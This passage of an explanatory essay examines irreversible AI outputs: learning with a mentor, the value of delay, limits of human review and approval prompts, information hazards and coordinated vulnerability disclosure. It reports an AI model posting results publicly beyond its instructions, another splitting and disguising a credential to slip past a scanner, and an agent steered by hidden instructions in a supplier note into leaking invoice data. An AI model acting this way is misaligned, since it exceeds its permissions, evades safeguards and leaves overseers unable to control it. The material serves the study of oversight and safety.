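Under these assumptions, the learner keeps a list of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It usually picks a policy at random according to the weights and follows it. Occasionally it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. The weights limit how many mistakes it makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous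 each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret and its rate of asking both go to zero.

### What the 2025 follow-up adds

The 2024 result covers only safety, and a robot that never moves may be safe but useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the learner to earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. The learner's actions now determine which situations it meets next, it may be unable to return from some of them, and nobody resets it.

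A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. A learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. If it tries one to find out, it cannot undo the choice. No method can guarantee success here without a further assumption, in this case that the learner has a mentor.

Their definition of regret compares the total rewards of a mentor and a learner who start in the same place and then act separately, so it counts all the reward the learner loses through a mistake. Some earlier definitions compared only what each would do in the situations the learner had reached. By those definitions, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad.

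Under much the same assumptions as before, they prove that the average regret per step and the rate of asking for help both go to zero. The proof shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the sense of the 2024 model also earns high reward in this harder setting. Earlier work with mentors covered environments with a finite number of states, where a learner could eventually ask about every state. The new result allows infinitely many states, which matters because real situations never repeat exactly.

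The guarantee can be very slow to take effect. In the follow-up, the number of questions grows on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If n is 1, a million decisions need about 32,000 questions, leaving out constant factors. If n is 10, they need about 534,000, so the learner asks a question for more than half of its decisions. Plaut and colleagues concede that the growth is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that examples collected beforehand could reduce it.

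They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Among other things, the learner must measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a detector that compared only widths would treat two very different cases as alike, and the learner would not ask for help.

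The learner also cannot be much safer than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues write that if some use of AI has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that use.

The model also leaves out learning from near misses, which are mistakes serious enough to teach people about irreversible harm but not to cause it. Somebody who survives a bad case of food poisoning, for example, may handle chicken more carefully for the rest of her life. Near misses could matter a great deal where a mentor isn't available, but Plaut and colleagues leave them to future work.

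### The value of waiting

Asking a mentor resembles checking an output before use, because the answer comes before the action. In the model, asking takes no time, but in practice, finding out whether an output is safe often means delaying its use. Economists have studied when such a delay is worthwhile.

The basic idea goes back to 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Henry each wrote about it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2008), retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to logging. If they keep it, they can still log it next year. If they log it and later learn that people valued the forest more than the timber, they cannot use that information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected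 benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it destroys.

The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if there is uncertainty and a chance to learn more before committing.

Suppose an AI has written a technical report that a company could publish. With probability 0.9 the report is harmless and brings in 10. Otherwise it gives away a trade secret and costs 50. Publishing it today is worth

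0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

The expected value is positive, so a company that considered only today's choice would publish. But suppose that a week's delay would reduce the gain by 1 and reveal for certain whether the secret is in the report. The company would then publish only a harmless report, and waiting is worth

0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Waiting is therefore better by 4.1. If the week revealed nothing, publishing at the end of it would be worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1, so the information is worth 5. The delay reduces the payoff by 0.9 on average, leaving a net gain of 4.1. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes these two amounts. The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of learning once the decision has been put off, which is 5 here. A related measure that economists use for business investments is the net advantage of waiting,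 which is 4.1.

Now suppose that the company could undo the harm completely for 5. Publishing at once would be worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5,

which is more than the 8.1 from waiting. The company should publish and repair the damage if necessary. In this example, publishing at once is the better choice whenever the repair costs less than 9. The report, the odds and the review are the same in both cases, and only the cost of undoing the harm has changed.

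A learner that improves by trial and error gets its information after acting, when it can help only with later decisions. A company that waits for information before acting can use it in the current decision, so waiting is useful even for an output that nobody will produce again.

### When waiting also does irreversible harm

The calculation assumed that delay had only a small downside. Sunstein objects that more than one option often leads to irreversible losses. If a government waits to cut greenhouse gas emissions, some of the gases will stay in the air for centuries. If it cuts them now, it can't recover the money it spends on equipment. It may also come to rely more on nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Fisher himself wrote that it isn't clear in the abstract whether irreversibility means countries should invest in controls later or sooner.

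Sunstein also notes that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time passes. If a company delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody will have that oil during those five years. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it calls for no special principle. The size of a harm matters as well as whether anyone can reverse it.

Sunstein concludes that waiting to learn makes sense only if people lose very little in the meantime. Suppose that, in this report's example, the delay reduces the gain by 6. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so publishing at once, which is worth 4, is slightly better even though the harm remains irreversible. Sunstein still supported precaution on climate change, where he judged that the permanent losses from warming justified the permanent costs of investing to reduce it.

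The same problem can arise with a single output. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends a drug for a patient with a severe infection. The drug might cause a fatal allergic reaction. A test tomorrow would show whether it will, but the infection might kill her tonight. Withholding the recommendation is an irreversible choice too, so a rule against irreversible outputs wouldn't help the doctor decide. The doctor would have to compare the two risks, and might look for a less effective drug that could keep the patient alive until the test came back.

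Sunstein describes another sense of irreversibility that such calculations tend to miss. People who mourn an extinct species mourn the loss of something unique, which they never valued the way they value money. He doesn't mean that such things are infinitely valuable, and he observes that people do put prices on the risk of losing them. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends the discussion to public health and medical practice. A company can reasonably value a trade secret at 50, but much of the difficulty with the patient's life is choosing a number, and arithmetic can't determine what it should be.

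## What a check before use can and cannot catch

Delaying an output or asking a mentor about it helps only if the review is reliable. Its reliability depends on what the reviewer sees, what standard they apply, which effects they have to predict and who makes the final decision.

Suppose an AI drafts a letter telling a hospital patient that her biopsy was normal, and a clerk checks it. He sees the letter but not the laboratory's file, and he checks only that the name and address are right. Nobody has asked him to predict what the patient will do after reading it, and she will cancel her next appointment. The manager who decides what goes out sends every letter the clerk has initialled. If the result belongs to another patient with the same surname, the mistake reaches the patient even though the clerk and the manager have both done their jobs.

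Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the outcome of a check depends on what the reviewer sees. In their main example, a user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent, which copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

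Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
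| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so trained staff might do better. A task-limited AI has fewer earlier steps where a problem could go unnoticed, but the reviewer may still not see the material it worked from.

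### A passed test and a harmless use

Checking that an output meets its specification doesn't show that using it will do no harm. For example, a mathematician might correctly prove that a payment program always sends the amount on an invoice to the account on that invoice, but the invoice may be forged. Likewise, a program that screens DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences can apply the list perfectly and still pass a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

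Proofs are also unavailable for much of what AI systems do. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that explicitly written software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will have to manage the remaining risks in other ways.

Most software checks are tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers who work with AI agents sometimes treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. This is riskier when an AI has written the tests as well. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by giving instructions to an AI, reports that AI-written tests can run and pass but are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people.

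Reviewers may also fail to notice that a test is irrelevant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work done by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Similarly, someone checking a calendar program might try ten dates in June but not 29 February. The participants caught far more defects in some tasks than in others, but were about equally confident in every task.

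### The arithmetic of rare misses

Suppose a system produces N outputs. A share p of them would do irreversible harm if used, and the check has a miss rate of m, meaning that it lets through a share m of the harmful ones. The chance that a given output is both harmful and missed is p × m. If the outputs are independent of one another, the chance that no harmful output gets through is (1 − pm)^N, which is very close to e^(−Npm) when pm is small. Therefore

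chance of at least one miss ≈ 1 − e^(−Npm).

Suppose an AI writes ten million letters a year, one in a million would do irreversible harm, and the check catches 90% of the harmful ones. Then Npm = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 1. On average, one harmful letter a year gets through, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%. If people could take the letters back, a company might accept one bad letter in ten million.

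A second reviewer with the same miss rate helps a great deal if the two make mistakes independently. Only 1% of harmful letters would then get past both, and the chance that at least one gets through would fall to about 10%. But reviewers with similar training tend to overlook similar things. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 5% of harmful letters get past both, and that chance is 39%.

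The difference grows with more reviewers. Three independent reviewers would bring the chance of an error getting past them all to just under 1%. If each new reviewer missed half of what had got past all the others, it would take eight reviewers to get below 1%.

### How far reviewers share their blind spots

Researchers can measure how much reviewers' misses overlap by planting errors in documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed, so the systems' misses overlapped only partly. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the combined reports may contain many.

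In all seven errors that nobody caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by reading it, but to spot an omission they have to know what should have been there. Adding reviewers may do little to catch omissions, because they would all be reading the same incomplete text.

In other studies, detection rates also depended heavily on the type of error and the reviewer. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, doing best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). About 83% of the problems it reported in a separate set of papers were real. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied how obvious the planted errors were. Three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest ones. Two open-weights reviewers built for machine-learning papers caught fewer than 3% of the errors even in that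 field. None of these studies shows how well the same systems would find a dangerous detail in a letter or a design.

Human review can catch many errors before an output is used, but not all of them. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also found that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify.

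A person who reads the AI's answer before forming their own opinion is not fully independent of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't describe any real product. They do suggest that reviewers can be much more likely to miss a fault when the AI presents it as a correct answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

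### How much checking is worth its cost

A miss rate also depends on how much work the reviewer does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written briefs against companies' financial statements. Each lookup showed it one line of a statement. It caught none of the defective briefs with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each level had only 25 defective briefs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

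The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. The nine lookups for a brief take 27 minutes and ten hours is 600 minutes, so checking everything saves time when more than 27 in 600 briefs, or 4.5%, contain an error. At lower error rates, letting some errors through and repairing the damage takes less time.

If instead nobody can repair an escaped error and it does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of work, checking every output is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.045%, or about one in 2,200. A company that decides how much to check based on the harm from ordinary mistakes will therefore check irreversible outputs far too little.

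### What a clean record shows

A company may reply that its system has produced thousands of outputs without harm. The rule of three from statistics is a quick way to judge such a record. After n harmless trials, the true rate of harm is probably below 3/n.

If the rate of harm is r, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. So if the rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of at least one harmful trial would have been more than 95%. For example, after 3,000 harmless letters, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 10,000 harmful letters if ten million were sent.

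In the earlier example, harmful letters got past the check at a rate of one in ten million. To show that the rate was no higher than this, the company would need 30 million harmless letters, or three years of output. But a system with exactly this rate would have a 95% chance of letting at least one harmful letter through during those three years.

The rule also depends on the trials resembling later use and on any harm being noticed. Someone who tests a letter-writing system only on polite customers learns little about how it answers angry ones.

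Testing the reviewer separately with planted faults is quicker than waiting for a rare harmful output to turn up. But a reviewer who catches all 30 planted faults in a test may still miss nearly 10% of faults. Litvak's benchmark has 100 errors, so a perfect score on it would show only that the reviewer probably misses fewer than 3% of errors of that kind.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All this assumes that an attentive reviewer could recognise a harmful output. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that nobody could recognise one from a sufficiently powerful AI. He made the case in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal.

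Yudkowsky argued that people can't learn everything a plan will do by reading it, because its effects depend on the world, much of which people understand poorly. A very capable machine would also be useful mainly because it knew things that people didn't. If people could foresee every effect of its plan, the machine would have to be weaker than they were in that field. He concluded that no output could be both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI systems.

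He thought ordinary science might solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he worried that people would have to succeed on "the first critical try", because failure would leave nobody to try again.

Christiano replied the same year that the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and anyone can see whether a website works, even if they couldn't build it.

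An AI model can also help people check an output. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike noted that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug that an AI model has flagged is real. This makes faults easier to confirm, though a fault that neither the person nor the model notices still gets through.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traced that intuition to NP, a class of mathematical problems that includes sudoku-like puzzles. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so its examples prove nothing about other problems. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every possible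 program whether it will stop.

One reply was that a reviewer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because she can reject one that baffles her and ask for another. This is a good answer for irreversible outputs, since refusing whatever she doesn't understand loses some useful outputs but avoids many dangerous ones. But it works only if she can tell when she doesn't understand, and the evenly confident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that people often can't.

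Another participant in the debate described hiring a contractor to write part of an app. A programmer who writes her own code can keep to techniques she understands, but a reviewer has to assess whatever the contractor sends. The reviewer can see whether the app runs but may have no practical way to establish that it has no security holes.

Wentworth later saw this as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he wrote that if he assumed checking was generally easy, most of his views would match Christiano's. A commenter on the post thought the question was very testable but would take a lot of work to test, partly because it would require studying many cases closely.

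Each position is strongest for a different kind of output. Christiano's fits outputs whose faults are visible in the output itself, such as a proof or a transfer to a known account. Wentworth's fits large programs and other complicated products, where a buyer can check some important properties but not others. Yudkowsky's fits plans and designs whose effects depend on things that nobody understands well. Similarly, a chemist can confirm that a new drug molecule is the one she ordered but can't tell from its structure everything it will do in a patient.

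Irreversibility weakens Christiano's argument in one respect. Checking is often easy in research because people can run the program, drive the prototype or repeat the experiment, and fix whatever goes wrong. If the first real use of an output can do irreversible harm and nobody can build a good enough trial, the reviewer has to predict the result instead of observing it.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

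Even a careful reviewer who could catch most faults needs time to look for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can inspect before merging it into the main version.

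By April 2026 the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

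Suppose human reviewers catch 90% of the harmful changes they look at, and nothing else catches any. Then 20% of all harmful changes would get through at 89% coverage, and 39% at 68% coverage. The AI reviewers presumably caught some of these and might have more than made up the difference, but He and colleagues didn't measure the miss rate of either kind of reviewer.

The researchers found that merge rates stayed essentially flat, as did the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid). Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that merge rates are a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and that revert rates don't count defects nobody has noticed.

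A stable revert rate is also no reassurance about harm that a revert can't undo, such as the exposure of customers' passwords.

The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points across 224 organisations. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, though teams merged them faster.

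Teams may also choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost no pull requests without review. Among projects that did skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without one, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing selectively may be a sensible use of scarce attention, provided teams can tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

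### Approval by habit

Many AI agents prompt the user to approve an action before they take it, and answering the prompt takes far less effort than reading code. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how people without a software background answer such prompts. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

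The people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven actions. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly matters. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The group spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. The timesheet wasn't real, and people may be more careful with their own files.

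Fatigue from too many questions doesn't neatly explain Yan's results. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 questions instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The two groups weren't asked about exactly the same actions, since a "never" rule blocked some without a question, but seeing fewer questions clearly didn't make these people stricter.

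With heavier use, the number of questions does seem to matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Because the paper examined only reported problems, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

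A record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that people checked what they approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Anthropic's estimate of human involvement in tool calls has the same limitation.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. This would let people spend their eight seconds on routine requests and several minutes on the few irreversible ones. A label may not be enough on its own, though, since about a third of Yan's participants who approved every action themselves allowed the timesheet's deletion after seeing a plain description of it.

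## Dangerous information that cannot be recalled

A backup can restore a timesheet that an AI wrongly deleted, but it doesn't help once a stranger has received the timesheet.

### How a text gets out of reach

Suppose an AI summarises the security of an office building, and a clerk puts the summary on a public website by mistake. Taking the page down before anyone opens it restores the earlier state. Once a visitor reads it, her browser stores a copy, a search engine may store another, and she may send the page to a friend. The company can then delete only its own copy, and it doesn't know how many others exist. Even without a copy, the visitor can remember that the back door doesn't lock, and a burglar who hears this from her may try the door the same night or two years later.

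The company suffers no loss until the burglary, but it can no longer take the information back once the first copy is out of its reach. That moment has no visible effect, so a quiet month after a leak is weak evidence that no harm will follow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that an internal model told to post its results only to Slack also posted them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

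Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, their highest class, even if someone can delete the message. R4 describes the disclosure, but the harm depends on what the information is and whether anyone can make it useless.

### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Checking such information for accuracy gives no protection because it is true, and a reviewer who corrects the mistakes in a dangerous text makes it more dangerous.

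Bostrom distinguished several ways information can create such a risk. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea alone. A well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb. Even the news that somebody has succeeded shows others that the attempt is worth making.

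An attention hazard comes from pointing out something people could already have known. An adversary has to search among many ways of doing harm to find an effective one. A text that identifies the few most promising saves them much of that search, even if every fact in it is public. Bostrom noted that this applies to defensive work too, since a careful study of a country's greatest weaknesses is also useful to its enemies.

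Each hazard poses a different problem for checking an output before use. A program can compare a text with a list of known passwords or sequences, but it will often miss an idea, which can be worded in many ways. An attention hazard may not lie in any single sentence. Suppose a city asks an AI to rank forty published bridge inspections by urgency. The ranking reveals no new fact about any bridge, but a saboteur could use it to choose which bridge to attack first.

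Bostrom was drawing up a catalogue, and he did not try to estimate how common or how serious these harms are.

### A password, a software flaw and a weapon method

Recalling information would require getting back every copy, including what people remember. People can neutralise information without recalling it, by changing the world so that it no longer helps anyone do harm.

The owner of a leaked password can make it useless in a minute, without help, by choosing a new one. Every copy of the old password still exists but no longer works. If a thief has already logged in, the change does not undo what he read or took.

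A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. The program's maintainers can release a patch to fix it, but the patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Thousands of people may need to install it, and some of them never will.

A method for making a weapon works because of physics, chemistry or biology, so no one can patch it like a software flaw. Governments can restrict the materials or prepare treatments for victims, which may make the method harder to use or less deadly, but these measures can take years.

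A page mistakenly left online for an hour can be a nuisance or a permanent danger, depending on what it contains. A leaked password cannot be recalled, but it is not an irreversible output if its owner changes it in time. A leaked weapon method may well be irreversible.

A software flaw can also expose other secrets. Researchers showed that two vulnerabilities found in 2026 in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, could reveal passwords held in a server's memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. If an attacker reads the passwords before the site's owner installs the patch, patching doesn't make them secret again, so the owner also has to change them.

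### Delaying release until a remedy exists

Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the maintainers, who prepare a patch, and the public gets the details later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. The deadline also pressures maintainers who might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

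Someone who finds a flaw may want to prove they knew about it without revealing it. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. In practice, nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. The name of the affected project stays hidden until the disclosure window closes.

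The method depends on keeping a flaw secret for weeks while telling more and more people about it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes, in five stages, a plan OpenAI proposed for flaws in widely used software. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Some affected organisations then get early notice, governments join, and the maintainers tell more distributors and operators. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance. They would decide whom to tell early by considering an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI warned that "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

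Suppose each organisation that knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 18% if 20 organisations know and 63% if 100 know. But an organisation that isn't told can't start preparing until the secret becomes public, when attackers can start too.

A secret flaw can also become known without a leak if someone else finds it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company reports that AI models increasingly rediscover one another's findings. If there were a 1% chance each day that someone else found a given flaw, the chance of rediscovery would be about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30.

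A shorter window doesn't help users if the maintainers miss the deadline, because the finder may then publish a flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic will agree on a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

For a weapon method, there may be no patch to wait for. Delay then gains time for other defences, or it becomes permanent secrecy.

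### Two months of secrecy over PHP

The two PHP flaws tested coordinated disclosure on a large scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and found an exploitable flaw on 11 August. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws. OpenAI, the maintainers and their partners then worked for two months on fixes and protections.

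Details of the PHP flaws leaked a day before the patches were due, Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. According to Tom's Hardware, the release was planned for 22 October, and the leak brought it forward to the 21st. Somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier, since Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

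Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by late that day. Some government websites went offline, and a large Japanese bank suspended some internet services as a precaution.

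These were attempts rather than successful break-ins, and one attacker with a script can make many of them. But they show how quickly people acted on the information once it was public. Without the two months of preparation, the same attempts would have begun before a patch existed. PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix, so the disclosure put anyone still running them at risk without giving them an official patch to install.

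### Found faster than fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave about 50 partner organisations early access. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

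Anthropic's running count of flaws in open-source software includes every severity. The earlier figures below come from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, published around June.

| | About June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
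| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, while the number without a known patch tripled. Some of the flaws without a known patch may not be real. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without that review. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release quietly. On the other hand, the figures may understate the remaining risk, because a flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, and many users may not have installed it.

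In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not fully explain. The later count only partly resolves these complaints, because it also comes from Anthropic and most of the individual flaws remain secret.

The main delay in patching flaws is human work. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code with another Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to reduce the burden by pairing its models with security engineers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found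 hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, with many more findings still confidential.

Rushing to patch vulnerabilities can also cause problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that public disclosures of vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year in mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. It also lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations that rushed patching may have caused.

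### Why a reviewer approves a dangerous text

Coordinated disclosure starts only after someone recognises that information is dangerous. Suppose a stranger asks a museum's AI when the guards change shift, then on later days asks which company made the alarm and which door the delivery vans use. A reviewer who sees one answer at a time may reasonably approve all three. Limiting the AI to one task at a time doesn't help, because the stranger combines the answers himself and could put each question to a different system.

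OpenAI encountered a technical version of this problem when a scanner blocked its internal model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never read the complete credential.

A reviewer also can't know what every reader is able to do. For a public text, the reader who matters is the most capable hostile one, and the reviewer will probably never meet him. She may judge a passage too vague to be useful because she couldn't use it herself. But if 100,000 people read it, and one in 50,000 has both the skill and the wish to misuse it, there is about an 86% chance that at least one such person sees it.

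Readers also become more able to exploit information after it is published. The Atlantic Council's article cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Someone with a capable model and a small budget may now be able to exploit a description that only a few specialists could have used in 2024.

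Sometimes nobody recognises the hazard when the information is released. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying flaw since 2024 but could find neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. A reviewer who approved a public discussion of the bug that year would have been following the best evidence available. Two years later, researchers using AI found an attack within two weeks. The reviewer decides once, on the day of release, but a text that was harmless then may become dangerous after other people have copies of it.

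### The objection that it is already available

Many people think these worries exaggerate what an AI adds. Language models are trained largely on public text, so a determined person could often find the same material with a search engine or in a library. Blocking the AI's answer would then hardly slow them down, but it would deprive students, doctors and engineers of useful help.

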